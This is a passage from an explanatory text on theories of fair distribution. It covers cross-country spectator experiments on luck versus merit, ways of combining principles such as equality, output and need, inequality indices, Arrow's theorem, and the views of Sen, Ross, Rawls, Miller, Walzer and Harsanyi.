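Each spectator faced one of three versions, assigned at random. In the luck version, a lottery had picked the winner. In the merit version, the more productive worker had won. The third version also used a lottery, but half of any money the spectator moved was lost.

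| Spectator's choice | Luck or merit | Luck, with a cost | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | $6 and $0 | $6 and $0 | 1 |
| Move some of it | $4.50 and $1.50 | $3.60 and $1.20 | 0.5 |
| Make them equal | $3 and $3 | $2 and $2 | 0 |

The Gini here is the gap divided by the total. For two people, this is twice the coefficient defined earlier, so it runs from 0 to 1.

*Fairness Across the World*, a 2020 draft of the results by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, reported that spectators accepted much more inequality when it came from merit than when it came from luck. The average Gini was 0.259 higher, as if about a quarter of all spectators had switched from equal shares to leaving everything with the winner. Destroying half of the transferred money raised the average Gini by only 0.050. The 2025 paper also concludes that the source of an inequality matters substantially more to people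 than the cost of reducing it.

Countries differed most over luck. The extremes in the 2020 draft were:

| | Lowest three | Highest three |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality accepted when luck decided | Norway, Canada, Netherlands | China, Vietnam, India |
| Inequality accepted when merit decided | Bangladesh, Tanzania, Malawi | Vietnam, Estonia, China |
| Extra inequality accepted for merit | India, China, Bangladesh | Canada, Australia, Portugal |

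The United States ranked fourth highest on merit but near the middle on luck. An earlier experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in every version. The Americans' average Gini was about 0.36 for luck and 0.56 for merit. In both countries the cost of redistribution made hardly any difference. A later experiment used the same method with MBA students in the United States, who accepted more inequality than Americans in general, with average Ginis of 0.43 for luck and 0.62 for merit.

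### Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians

The researchers sort people into three types. *Egalitarians* equalise the pay even when one worker produced more. *Meritocrats* accept inequality that comes from merit but not from luck. *Libertarians* accept inequality from either source. Since each spectator made only one choice, the researchers can estimate the share of each type but can't tell which type a given person is. Suppose 40 out of 100 spectators accept some inequality in the luck version, and 75 out of another 100 accept some in the merit version. The researchers would infer that 40% are libertarians, 25% are egalitarians and 35% are meritocrats.

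According to the 2025 paper, the meritocratic view is most common in the Western world, and the libertarian and egalitarian views have substantial support in many countries. In the comparison of Americans with Norwegians, the share of meritocrats was about the same, but the United States had many more libertarians and Norway had many more egalitarians.

The worldwide shares are less certain. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, a newspaper account of the working paper, puts them at about 50% meritocrats, 30% egalitarians and just under 20% libertarians. It also gives average Ginis of 0.366 for luck, 0.417 for luck with a cost and 0.678 for merit. These figures are inconsistent. No pair can have a Gini above 1, so an average of 0.366 means that at least 36.6% of spectators accepted some inequality from luck. The definition above makes all of them libertarians, which is more than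 the newspaper's share of just under 20%. The newspaper's gap between merit and luck, 0.312, is also larger than the 0.259 in the researchers' own draft. Its shares are therefore not safe to rely on.

Because the method's three shares always add up to 100%, it can't detect anyone who holds some other view. The labels may also oversimplify people's views. Hufe and Weishaar (2025) found in *Just Cheap Talk?* that most of their respondents took positions between strict egalitarianism and strict libertarianism.

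People who agree about fairness can still disagree about taxes, because they have different beliefs about how the rich got rich. A meritocrat will call incomes unfair if they think those incomes mostly reflect luck rather than work. Across the 60 countries, people on average thought luck shaped inequality more than merit did. In *Attitudes to inequality*, Almås and colleagues say the evidence fits a self-serving bias in these beliefs.

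### Does leaving things alone mean approving of them?

Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway in *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that the libertarian view was most common in China and India. *Luck or merit?*, an AlphaGalileo press release on the published paper, reports that most people in both countries opposed redistributing gains from luck. In a follow-up study, Tungodden and two colleagues examined how adults judge unequal rewards between pairs of children as young as five. Chinese adults accepted unequal rewards from luck among five-year-olds almost as readily as among adults, while Norwegians accepted almost none.

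But somebody who leaves $6 with a lottery winner may feel that it's not their place to interfere, without thinking the result is fair. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) tested this idea on students at elite universities in China and France, and varied how unequal the starting split was. The Chinese students left the money where it was more often than the French did, whether the split was very unequal or relatively equal. The researchers think this reflects reluctance to make an active choice more than a belief that luck is fair. The reluctance was strongest among students from working-class and farming families, and absent among those whose families had closer ties to the private sector.

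The results differ again when people are asked directly. Urban (2025), in *Inequality acceptance in China*, reports a large survey in which Chinese respondents rated hard work and talent as much fairer sources of inequality than luck, as Americans largely did. People may also understand the word "luck" differently. Tungodden pointed out that some cultures don't believe in luck, because they think everything that happens has a meaning.

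Small changes in presentation also affect how much inequality people accept. In another spectator experiment, making "no redistribution" more prominent raised the average Gini from 0.34 to 0.62, a larger difference than the worldwide study found between luck and merit. The comparison between luck and merit still holds, because spectators in both versions chose from the same options. But the level of inequality that people accept is much less certain, as is any count of libertarians that depends on it.

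### Hypothetical answers and real choices

Yaari and Bar-Hillel said they had no evidence that people would divide real fruit the way they divided imaginary fruit. Hufe and Weishaar later compared real and hypothetical choices and found that high stakes did not significantly change the fairness views they measured. They concluded that unpaid survey questions are informative if the scenarios are realistic.

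People behave differently when their own money is involved than when they are deciding about others. In *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest*, Czarnik had people earn money by decoding passages of a medieval Polish chronicle. He compared what they judged fair before they knew their own position with what they did afterwards, and the vast majority abandoned the fairness norm once they stood to lose by it. They probably believe in the norm but want the money more, though the result could also mean that people don't believe what they say about fairness. If they do believe it, a spectator or someone answering a hypothetical question gives a better idea of what people think is fair than someone with money at stake.

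The views people reveal in these games are also related to their politics. Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, surveyed people in the United States and five European countries and found large differences between egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians in support for taxes and transfers. Beliefs about how far merit explains incomes strongly predicted meritocrats' support for redistribution, but predicted other people's less well. We should expect this if the three labels describe real differences in how people think.

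### Opinion as evidence

Even if we knew exactly what everyone thought was fair, they could still be wrong. Most people in many past societies accepted slavery, and an accurate poll would have shown that they did. When Norwegians and Chinese people disagree about lottery winnings, at least one group is mistaken, unless fairness is whatever the local majority says it is.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel thought the answers should count for something all the same. They describe the search for a theory of fairness as a loop:

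1. List the conditions that a division rule ought to meet.
2. Check that some rule meets them all.
3. Find every rule that does.
4. See what else those rules imply, and if it is unacceptable, change the conditions and start again.

The search ends when no further change would be an improvement, a state that Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. Step 4 needs a test of whether a result is unacceptable, and Yaari and Bar-Hillel's test is whether it clashes with the moral judgements people make when they have nothing to gain. They accepted that a good enough theory may eventually overrule those judgements, but thought the subject was still a long way from having one. Until then, someone who defends a rule that only 2% of people choose should explain why so few do.

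This seems right, partly because philosophical arguments rely on intuitions too. The levelling-down objection, Casal's hospital and Behrle's magic house all depend on the reader's reaction, and when a philosopher writes that "we" find something unfair, a survey can check who shares that reaction. One could object that philosophers' reactions are worth more because they have thought harder about the cases. That objection has some force, since five minutes at the end of an exam is not much time to reflect. But 44 economists and graduate students who had several weeks to think about one of the fruit questions gave much the same answers as the applicants.

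Sensitivity to wording isn't always a fault in such evidence, though it is usually treated as one, as it was with the questionnaires on whether people judge inequality by ratios or differences. Changing "vitamins" to "tastes" changes the answers because it changes a fact that may matter morally, and Dworkin argued on separate grounds that it does. Making one option more prominent changes no such fact, so the resulting shift in answers looks like noise. One way to tell the two cases apart is to show people both versions and ask whether they stand by giving different answers. Yaari and Bar-Hillel didn't do this, since they showed each applicant only one question.

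People's opinions about fairness affect how they behave, even when those opinions are mistaken. Fehr and Wu (2026), in *An agenda for real-world fairness*, point out that workers who think a pay cut is unfair put in less effort, and that fairness concerns can change outcomes in markets and politics even when only some people have them. If Ben thinks equal shares are unfair to him, he may work 10 hours next week instead of 30, which would leave fewer coins to divide under any rule.

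## Putting several principles into one formula

Many people share more than one of the concerns that the researchers label separately. Someone may think that Ana should gain from producing more, that Chloe should have enough to live on, and that large gaps are bad even if both conditions are met. Philosophers call this view *pluralism*. It holds that fairness consists of several basic principles, none of which reduces to the others. A pluralist can still divide 1,200 coins by a formula, but has to decide how to combine the principles.

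### Weights and strict order

One common method is to take a weighted average of the divisions that the principles imply, with weights that sum to 1. The other is a strict order, in which we satisfy one principle completely before considering another.

| Rule | Coins in the pot | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on equality, output and need | 1,200 | 400 | 367 | 433 |
| Half on output, a quarter each on equality and need | 1,200 | 450 | 375 | 375 |
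| Need first, then output | 1,200 | 200 | 300 | 700 |
| Equal weights on equality, output and need | 1,500 | 500 | 458 | 542 |
| Need first, then output | 1,500 | 350 | 400 | 750 |

Raising the weight on output from a third to a half moves Chloe from the largest share to a tie for the smallest. The result also depends on which principles are included. If we add hours and weight all four principles equally, Ben gets the most, with 425 to Ana's 400 and Chloe's 375.

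Averaging can also violate a principle that would have been easy to satisfy. With 1,500 coins, everybody's needs could be met with 300 left over, yet the equal-weights rule leaves Chloe 158 short of what she needs. That may be tolerable if having a little less only makes her life a little worse, but not if need works as in Frankfurt's example, where a person who gets four-fifths of what they need to survive still dies.

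Applying the principles in a strict order avoids this, but only some of them can go first. Dividing by output always uses up the whole pot, so if output came first, nothing would remain for need. Need can go first because people's needs can be fully met. But with 1,200 coins, putting need first gives Ana nothing for producing half the output, even if Chloe would hardly miss her last few coins.

Combining the principles is simple arithmetic once someone has chosen their weights or order, but that choice is a moral judgement, and the arithmetic doesn't help with it.

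### Deriving a formula from conditions

General conditions might narrow the choice, as they did for bankruptcy. *Proportional redistribution* (Martínez and Moreno-Ternero, 2025) studies a society in which each person has an income and a need, and a rule redistributes the total income. In the workshop, each person's income would be the value of what they produced, which was 600, 400 and 200 coins.

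They first require equal treatment of equals and scale invariance, as in claims problems, and that small changes in the facts make small changes in the shares. They then add two conditions:

- No group can gain by reshuffling incomes and needs among its own members.
- If income arrives in two parts while needs stay the same, redistributing the parts separately gives the same result as redistributing them together.

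A rule meets all of these conditions exactly when it is a weighted sum of a person's own income, a share in proportion to need and an equal share, with fixed weights that add up to 1. The first two rows of the table use this formula. So the conditions justify the form of the formula but put no other limit on the weights, which can even be negative.

The paper's main theorem replaces the condition about two parts with two others. *Stability* requires that applying the rule to its own result changes nothing. *Dummy* requires that someone with no income and no need gets nothing. Only two rules then meet all the conditions: laissez-faire, which leaves everyone with their own income, and *proportional redistribution*, which divides the total in proportion to need. The workshop would have to choose between 600, 400 and 200 under the first rule and 200, 300 and 700 under the second.

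Martínez and Moreno-Ternero read this as strong support for proportional redistribution, since almost any condition that makes needs count would rule out laissez-faire. They describe proportional redistribution as a compromise between laissez-faire and full redistribution, which gives everyone the same amount. In the workshop, though, it isn't a numerical compromise, because Ana's 200 coins are fewer than she would get under either extreme and Chloe's 700 are more.

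The argument relies heavily on Stability. The equal-weights rule turns incomes of 600, 400 and 200 into 400, 367 and 433. If we treat those as the new incomes and apply the rule again, we get 333, 356 and 511, and further repetition approaches 300, 350 and 550, which don't depend on output at all. But someone who thinks Ana's output gives her a claim has no reason to apply the rule twice, because redistribution doesn't change the fact that she made 60 units. Dummy is also open to objection, since an egalitarian would give an equal share to a fourth person who made nothing and needed nothing.

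A pluralist can therefore reject stability. The paper also shows that the remaining conditions then allow any weighted average of own income and proportional redistribution, with weights that may change with the ratio of total income to total need. The rule "need first, then output" belongs to this family if shortages reduce everyone's need by the same percentage. Its weight on output is 0 until the pot reaches 1,200 coins, 20% at 1,500 and 50% at 2,400. So a strict order of priority can be a weighted average whose weights depend on how much there is to share.

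### An index of unfair inequality

Economists have also combined principles to measure income unfairness in whole countries. In *Measuring Unfair Inequality*, Hufe, Kanbur and Peichl (2022) propose an index based on equality of opportunity and freedom from poverty. It measures how far actual incomes are from a distribution that satisfies both principles.

Earlier attempts to combine principles used one only to adjust the other. If half the people from every background are poor, a measure that compares the prospects of different backgrounds, and uses poverty only to discount those prospects, could show no unfairness, because prospects are still equal across backgrounds.

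A working version of the index, Hufe, Kanbur and Peichl (2018), sets out the construction in detail. We can illustrate it with the four people from the earlier example of unequal opportunity. The two with less educated parents earn 10 and 30, and the other two earn 30 and 50. The poverty line is 18, which is 60% of the median income.

1. Raise everyone below the line exactly to it, and pay for this with a flat tax on the part of other people's incomes above the line. This costs 8, a seventh of those excess incomes, and leaves 18 and 28.3 in one group and 28.3 and 45.4 in the other.
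2. Equalise the average income of the groups without touching anyone at the line. A flat tax or subsidy on incomes above the line does this for each group. The fair incomes are 18 and 42 in one group, and 24.5 and 35.5 in the other. Both groups now average 30.
3. For each person, calculate ln(fair ÷ actual) + (actual ÷ fair) − 1, and average the results.

The index is 0.071. If the fair distribution gave everyone 30, the same formula would give 0.147, which is the mean logarithmic deviation of the four incomes. The index is 48% of that figure, so on this account 48% of the inequality is unfair. Using only equality of opportunity would give 40%, and using only freedom from poverty would give 26%. These two shares overlap because the poorest person falls short under both principles.

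The highest fair income, 42, goes to someone who now earns 30, while the poorest person gets only 18. In this version a poor person has a claim to exactly the poverty line, so the rest of the compensation for their group's background goes to the group's better-off member. The example exaggerates the effect because it has only four people, but a prioritarian would object to it in a population of any size.

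The published paper applies the index to the United States from 1969 to 2014, and to the United States and 31 European countries in 2010. Unfair inequality in the United States kept pace with the growth in total inequality after 1980, mainly because parents' education and occupation came to matter more for their children's incomes. Hufe (2021) adds, in the version of the paper in his thesis, *Essays on Equality of Opportunity*, that unfair inequality there grew faster than total inequality from the 1990s. In 2010 the United States was among the most unfair of the 32 countries. In the most unfair European countries, the main cause of unfair inequality was instead the poverty that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

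Some of these conclusions changed between versions. The 2018 paper found that most of the increase in American inequality between the early 1980s and the early 1990s was fair, and that poverty and unequal opportunity contributed equally to the unfair increase afterwards. By 2021 the researchers had replaced the relative poverty line (60% of the median) with an absolute one comparable between countries. We can't tell from the results how much of the difference this change explains, but the choice of line matters. In the four-person example, raising it from 18 to 25 increases the unfair share from 48% to 73%. In the 2018 estimates for Europe, adding freedom from poverty to equality of opportunity doubled unfair inequality on average.

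Other choices affect the index too. In the four-person example, the person who is 8 below their fair income adds twice as much to the total as the person who is 14.5 above theirs, because the distance formula gives more weight to shortfalls. Hufe's baseline counts differences in effort as unfair when they come from people's backgrounds, as Roemer does and Barry would not. An index could also combine more than two principles, and an article in the newsletter of the data centre LIS (2018) describes a related set of measures that adds freedom from affluence. Hufe accepts that the line between fair and unfair is a normative choice, and tests his results against alternatives.

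### When all we have is rankings

The formulas so far add up coins, which are the same unit for everybody. Suppose instead that we know only how each person ranks the options, and want to turn these rankings into one. Ana, Ben and Chloe might rank the three principles by how fair they think them:

- Ana ranks output above equality and equality above need.
- Ben ranks equality above need and need above output.
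- Chloe ranks need above output and output above equality.

Two of the three prefer output to equality, two prefer equality to need, and two prefer need to output. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle.

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He asked for a rule that meets these conditions:

- *Ordering*: the result is a complete ranking with no circles.
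- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- *Pareto*: if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the result.
- *Independence*: how the result ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- *No dictator*: there is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail.

With at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five. For example, suppose a rule gives each option 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. Ana and Ben both rank equality first, need second and output last, while Chloe ranks need first, output second and equality last. Equality and need tie with 4 points each. If Chloe then moves output to last, equality wins by 5 points to 4. Nobody has changed how they rank equality against need, so the rule fails independence.

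The theorem also applies when the possible divisions are ranked by principles, such as equality, output and need, instead of by people. A dictator is then a principle with strict priority over the others. So if a pluralist can only rank divisions by each principle, and accepts the theorem's other conditions, one principle must always take priority. A weighted average avoids this because it uses information about *how much* better one division is than another by each principle.

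Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) argue against the conclusion, drawn by some economists, that Arrow's theorem had ended the project of judging societies by a social welfare function. One can drop Arrow's independence condition, for instance, as Fleurbaey does when he ranks people by reference packs of bread and wine. His ranking of two divisions of the bread and wine depends on which reference packs people find as good as their shares, even though those packs are in neither division.

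### What comparing welfare makes possible

Another solution is to allow comparisons of welfare between people. The rules we can then use depend on what we can compare. Suppose two people have welfare levels of 1 and 25 under policy P, and 9 and 16 under policy Q. P has the larger total, 26 against 25.

If we can compare only levels of welfare, such as "Ana is worse off than Ben", only the order of the numbers matters. Their square roots would describe the situation equally well, but Q now has the higher total, 7 against 6 for P, so adding up welfare makes no sense here. Leximin still works because the worst-off person does better under Q on either scale.

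If we can compare only gains and losses, such as "Ana gains more than Ben loses", the starting point of each person's scale is arbitrary. Adding 20 to the first person's numbers gives 21 and 25 under P, and 29 and 16 under Q. P's total is still larger by 1. But the lowest number is now higher under P, whereas before it was higher under Q. We therefore can't use leximin with these comparisons, because its ranking depends on an arbitrary choice.

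| What we can compare between people | Rules that become possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Levels of welfare | Maximin and leximin |
| Gains and losses | The utilitarian sum |
| Levels, gains and ratios | All of these, and prioritarian sums such as the sum of square roots |

In the 1970s, economists including Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers turned these observations into theorems. Their theorems keep independence, use a slightly stronger Pareto condition, and require that people's names don't matter. If we can compare only people's gains and losses, the utilitarian sum is the only rule that meets these conditions. If we can compare only their levels, and we also require a mild concern for the worse off and that the rule ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect, the only rule left is leximin.

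This does not settle the argument between utilitarians and Rawls, because anyone who believes we can compare both levels and gains can use either rule and still has to choose between them. Most people seem to believe we can compare both when they decide which of two friends to help.

### Several goods at once

Most of these rules use a single number for each person. When people have several goods, it is natural to judge the distribution of each good separately. *Fairness in Europe* (2022) measured inequality of opportunity in income, education and health for 29 countries in 2019. Opportunities were more equal in education and health than in income. The three measures were imperfectly correlated, so a country's position depends on which goods we count.

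Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, found that even a cautious version of the transfer principle can conflict with the Pareto condition as soon as two people's preferences differ. This version applies when one person has more of every good than another. It holds that a transfer from the richer to the poorer is no change for the worse, provided that the richer person still has at least as much of everything afterwards. If everyone has the same preferences, the principle fits easily with the Pareto condition.

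We can illustrate this with the earlier example, in which the bread lover values a loaf as much as three bottles of wine, and the wine lover values a bottle as much as three loaves.

| Situation | Bread lover has | Wine lover has | Value to the bread lover, in bottles | Value to the wine lover, in loaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 loaves, 1 bottle | 8 loaves, 6 bottles | 22 | 26 |
| B | 7 loaves, 3 bottles | 8 loaves, 4 bottles | 24 | 20 |
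| C | 6 loaves, 8 bottles | 1 loaf, 7 bottles | 26 | 22 |
| D | 4 loaves, 8 bottles | 3 loaves, 7 bottles | 20 | 24 |

1. B is at least as good as A, because the wine lover has more of both goods and gives 2 bottles to the bread lover.
2. C is better than B, because both people prefer it.
3. D is at least as good as C, because the bread lover has more of both goods and gives 2 loaves to the wine lover.
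4. A is better than D, because both people prefer it.

These comparisons form a circle. Giving either principle strict priority over the other doesn't break it, because no two steps disagree about the same pair of situations.

The total stock of goods changes between B and C. Fleurbaey and Trannoy proved that when the stock is fixed, a ranking can meet both requirements with two people, but not with three or more. They suggest ranking situations by the size of the stock needed to support a fair and efficient division that nobody would prefer to what they have. This respects people's preferences, but somebody has to choose the fixed proportions of goods in the stock, as with the reference pack.

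They also point out that the conflict matters only if we want to follow people's preferences. A black market in kidneys gives us some evidence of what poor people would accept for one and what rich people would pay, but we might refuse to count that evidence. In such cases, we can still judge the distribution of each good directly.

### Asserting only what the criteria agree on

Arrow required a complete ranking, which Amartya Sen thought was often too much to ask. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen imagined three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. Sen thought each child had a serious argument, and that impartial people might never agree on who should get the flute. But he thought we could call some things unjust without such agreement. We can rank one option above another when it is better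 by every reasonable criterion, and leave the remaining pairs unranked.

Economists already do this when they rank two distributions only if their Lorenz curves don't cross. The same method works with different principles. Here are three tests of the workshop's options, on all of which a lower number is better:

| Division of 1,200 coins | Gini | Total shortfall from needs | Coins that would have to move to match output |
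|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0 | 300 | 200 |
| By output | 0.222 | 500 | 0 |
| By need | 0.278 | 0 | 500 |
| Everything to Ben | 0.667 | 900 | 800 |

The last division, which gives everything to Ben, is worse than each of the others on all three tests, so we can reject it without choosing any weights. We could not reject it on grounds of Pareto efficiency, because it is efficient. Comparing the other three divisions test by test does not rank them, because each comes first on a different test.

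The agreement can also limit how much a person should get. Whatever weights we put on equality, output and need, the average gives Ben between 300 and 400 coins, while Chloe's share can range from 200 to 700. So the three could settle Ben's share fairly closely while still disagreeing about most of Chloe's. But adding hours to the list raises Ben's upper limit to 600. Counting more criteria as reasonable leaves less agreement, and Sen's method doesn't determine which ones to admit.

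Sen accepted that people must sometimes act on an incomplete ranking. He used the old story of the donkey that starved because it couldn't decide between two haystacks. Either haystack would have been a sensible choice, since neither was worse than the other and both were better than starving. Ana, Ben and Chloe could likewise pick any division that no other beats on every test. Unlike the donkey, though, they have to justify their choice to each other. If they divide the coins by output, Chloe gets 200 instead of 700, and she will want a better reason than that no other division beat it on every test.

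## How to choose when the principles conflict

Ana and Ben could tell Chloe that fairness has no single definition, so they had to choose something. They would have an argument for this:

1. Fairness requires us to treat like cases alike, but this formal rule doesn't specify which likenesses count.
2. We can fill the blank with need, output, equality and so on, and the resulting rules conflict.
3. No neutral fact shows that one way of filling it is correct. A neutral fact is one that people can accept whatever they already think is fair.
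4. So fairness has no single definition.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is nearly right. The formal rule would let the three divide the coins by height, but someone who called that fair would seem not to know what "fair" means. So the word's ordinary meaning rules out a few ways of filling the blank, but it doesn't help us choose between need and output.

Some disputes about fairness are only about words. Vallentyne distinguishes comparative fairness, which requires that everybody get the same proportion of what they are due, from fairness in the fuller sense, which requires that they get all of it. If the pot held 600 coins and the three divided it by need, each would get half of what they need. That is fair in the first sense but not the second, so two people could disagree about whether it is fair only because they use the word differently. Ana and Chloe, however, disagree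 about what each of them is due.

Principles that conflict in theory may also agree about most real choices. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, thought that Rawls's theory and utilitarianism would usually have similar practical results. But the second premise requires only that some conflicts exist, like the one in which Chloe gets 500 coins more under one rule than under another.

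The third premise is true mainly because it sets such a high standard. None of the axioms, indices and surveys described so far shows which principle should prevail without a moral judgement. But no neutral fact shows that cruelty is wrong either, since a person who cared nothing for others could accept all the facts and still not object to it. Most of us don't conclude from this that cruelty is neither right nor wrong. One could answer that nearly everybody agrees about cruelty. That is a real difference, but it concerns how many people agree, not whether neutral facts settle the question.

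Even if all three premises are true, they show only that people don't agree on a definition of fairness. Doctors once disagreed about whether bacteria cause stomach ulcers, though there was a correct answer. The comparison is imperfect because the doctors broadly agreed on what evidence would settle the question. When informed and impartial people keep disagreeing about fairness, that is some reason to doubt that a single answer exists, but it is not proof.

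### The case for a single principle

*Monists* think that one basic principle underlies all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* gives Immanuel Kant as an example, because he can be read as deriving every other moral principle from one.

Utilitarians are monists too, and they can explain why the other principles appeal to us. Giving coins to Chloe usually does more good than giving them to someone whose needs are already met. Paying Ana for her output encourages her to make more, and large gaps cause resentment. On this view, need, desert and equality are rules of thumb for producing welfare, and when they conflict we should choose the distribution that produces the most welfare. Rawls reports that John Stuart Mill thought there had to be one such standard, because otherwise there would be no umpire between competing rules. A pure desert theorist can also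 use a single standard, desert, and say that Chloe's need gives the others a reason of charity to help her but not a reason of justice.

Wanting a principle that settles these conflicts doesn't show that one exists, and utilitarians and desert theorists would choose different ones. Rawls thought that pluralism might be true, and that the only way to refute it was to produce the principle that accounts for our judgements about particular cases. That is a fair demand, but the survey about grapefruit and avocados suggests that it will be hard to meet, since people divided the fruit differently depending on whether the same numbers described vitamins or tastes. A monist can still reply that some of those judgements are mistaken.

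### Weighing each case

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross listed seven basic duties: to keep promises, make up for wrongs, repay kindness, distribute goods according to merit, benefit others, improve ourselves and avoid harming people. He called them *prima facie* duties, meaning that each counts in favour of an act but other duties can outweigh it. He argued that when they conflict, we have to judge which is weightiest in the circumstances.

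Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe had promised each other to divide the coins by output. They should probably keep the promise if Chloe would only have to give up a holiday, but perhaps not if she would lose her home.

Critics complained that Ross listed unrelated duties and didn't explain how to choose when they conflict. The essay *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* defends him on both points. Ross reduced common-sense morality to a few basic duties and derived others from them. For example, he thought lying is wrong because it usually harms someone and breaks an implicit promise to speak truthfully. He eventually cut his list to five by treating the duties to reward merit and to improve ourselves as parts of the duty to do good.

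When duties conflict, the duty to keep a promise has weight beyond the good that keeping it would do. If keeping and breaking a promise would do equal good, we should keep it, and breaking it is justified only if that would do considerably more good. Ross also thought that some kinds of duty are generally weightier than others, and that helping others should come before keeping a promise only when the good is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. On a strong reading, no amount of good could justify breaking the most solemn promises. The essay rejects this view for promises but treats it as plausible for grave harms, such as killing an innocent child.

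Rawls thought that a view like Ross's was only "half a conception" of justice, because the weights matter as much as the principles. When people argue about fair wages, those with more ability and education tend to stress skill and training, while those with less tend to stress need. If nobody can give reasons for their weights, the discussion ends, and the outcome may depend on who has more power. We could graph the trade-offs between total welfare and equality that a person finds equally just, but the graph would describe that person's weights without justifying them.

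A pluralist can answer that knowing which considerations matter is useful, and that impartial people may weigh them in similar ways. Rawls accepted that if they did, being unable to state the principle behind their weights would make no practical difference. So his complaint is strongest where people's weights differ widely. Some questions about the fruit produced large majorities and others split people almost evenly, so balancing may work for some problems and not others.

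### Putting the principles in order

Rawls's solution was a fixed order of priority, with equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, then the difference principle. Under this order, no gain in income can justify a loss of basic liberty, so we never have to weigh one against the other.

If principles are strictly ranked, as in Rawls's theory, a small gain on a higher principle outweighs any gain on a lower one. Suppose a reform would double the incomes of the poorest tenth but make it very slightly harder for their children to become judges. Under Rawls's ranking, the reform would be unjust, though many of the poorest families would probably vote for it.

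Rawls admitted that a strict order can't be exactly correct in general, and offered it as an approximation that works under certain social conditions. He also saw an advantage in citizens publicly committing to equal liberties once and for all, instead of letting those liberties depend on uncertain calculations of welfare. This is a good reason to put free speech beyond bargaining, but a weaker reason to give opportunity absolute priority over income. Somebody also has to decide when the approximation fails, which brings back the balancing that the order was supposed to avoid.

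### Different principles for different settings

Perhaps the principles don't conflict, because each applies to a different kind of relationship. The British political philosopher David Miller described three such relationships in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999). People with close ties, such as a family, should distribute goods by need. A joint enterprise, such as a business, should reward people according to their contribution. Citizens of the same state should have equal rights and standing. On this view, Ana, Ben and Chloe should divide the coins by need if they are siblings who share a household, but by output if they are only business partners.

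But siblings often run businesses together, so Ana could insist that the workshop is a business while Chloe insists that it is a family. Miller presented his three relationships as simplified types that real groups combine. His approach doesn't remove the disagreement, but it gives the siblings a more definite subject to discuss, which is how they live and work together.

Different institutions can also serve different principles. Rawls describes a policy that bases wages on skill and effort and meets needs through welfare payments. The workshop could pay 600, 400 and 200 coins, and the state could give Chloe the 500 she still needs. This solves the problem within the workshop, but the state must raise the 500 coins through taxes, and citizens will disagree about whom to tax.

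Unfairness in one setting can cause unfairness in another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that women compete in the job market at a disadvantage because they do more of the childcare. We can't judge whether a woman's pay reflects a fair chance to contribute without looking at how her family divides its work.

The American philosopher Michael Walzer matched principles to types of goods instead of types of relationships. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argued that what a good means to the members of a society determines how they should distribute it. If people understand medical care as a response to illness, it should go to the sick. Public offices should go to the qualified and prizes to those who earn them. Walzer didn't object to some people having much more money than others, provided they could not use it to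 buy votes, offices or better treatment in court.

People may disagree about what a good means, as Americans have for decades over whether medical care is a need that the community should meet or a service to buy. Agreement raises a worse problem, because if everyone in a caste society believed that the upper castes should have the best food, that distribution would be just on Walzer's view. Walzer accepted this, but doubted that the lower castes in such societies really share the belief. Where people disagree, he thought, a just society gives them ways to express the disagreement and settle it. That is sensible, but the distribution then depends on a procedure for making decisions rather than on what the good means.

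### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Rawls tried to find principles that everyone could accept by imagining a fair way to choose them. In his *original position*, people choose the principles for their society behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their class, talents, tastes or attitude to risk. Each wants the best for themselves and their descendants, but nobody can favour principles that suit their own circumstances. Rawls held that the principles they would choose are the just ones.

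Harsanyi had used nearly the same device in the 1950s, before Rawls did, and it led him to a different principle. We can compare the two using the four schemes from the discussion of maximin:

| Scheme | Welfare of three people | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12, 20, 40 | 24 | 12 |
| C | 13, 14, 15 | 14 | 13 |
| D | 13, 14, 30 | 19 | 13 |

Harsanyi would choose B, by the following reasoning:

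1. If you don't know who you will be, you should think yourself equally likely to be anybody.
2. With *n* people, your expected welfare is therefore the sum of everybody's welfare divided by *n*, which is the average.
3. A rational person chooses the highest expected welfare.
4. So people behind the veil would choose the society with the highest average welfare.

Rawls rejected the first step. People behind the veil have no evidence about their chances, and treating ignorance as if it were equal probability seemed to him a poor basis for a decision that will bind their descendants. He thought they would look at the worst that could happen under each option, which leads to the difference principle and here to scheme D. He admitted that this is an unusual way to make decisions. It becomes plausible when three conditions hold:

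- People can't estimate the probabilities.
- They care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee themselves.
- The other options could lead to results they could hardly accept, such as serfdom.

Harsanyi replied that maximin leads to absurd choices. Suppose you live in New York and can have a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, which you would have to fly to. Under maximin you should take the dull job, however small the risk, because the plane might crash. By the same reasoning, you could never cross a street. In another of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer. If the worst off have priority, the cancer patient gets the drug.

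The job example doesn't damage Rawls's argument much, because we have a good idea how rarely planes crash and most people care a great deal about having a better job. The antibiotic example is harder for him. He could say that the difference principle is for designing institutions, not treating patients, but a health service is an institution, and it needs a rule for allocating scarce drugs.

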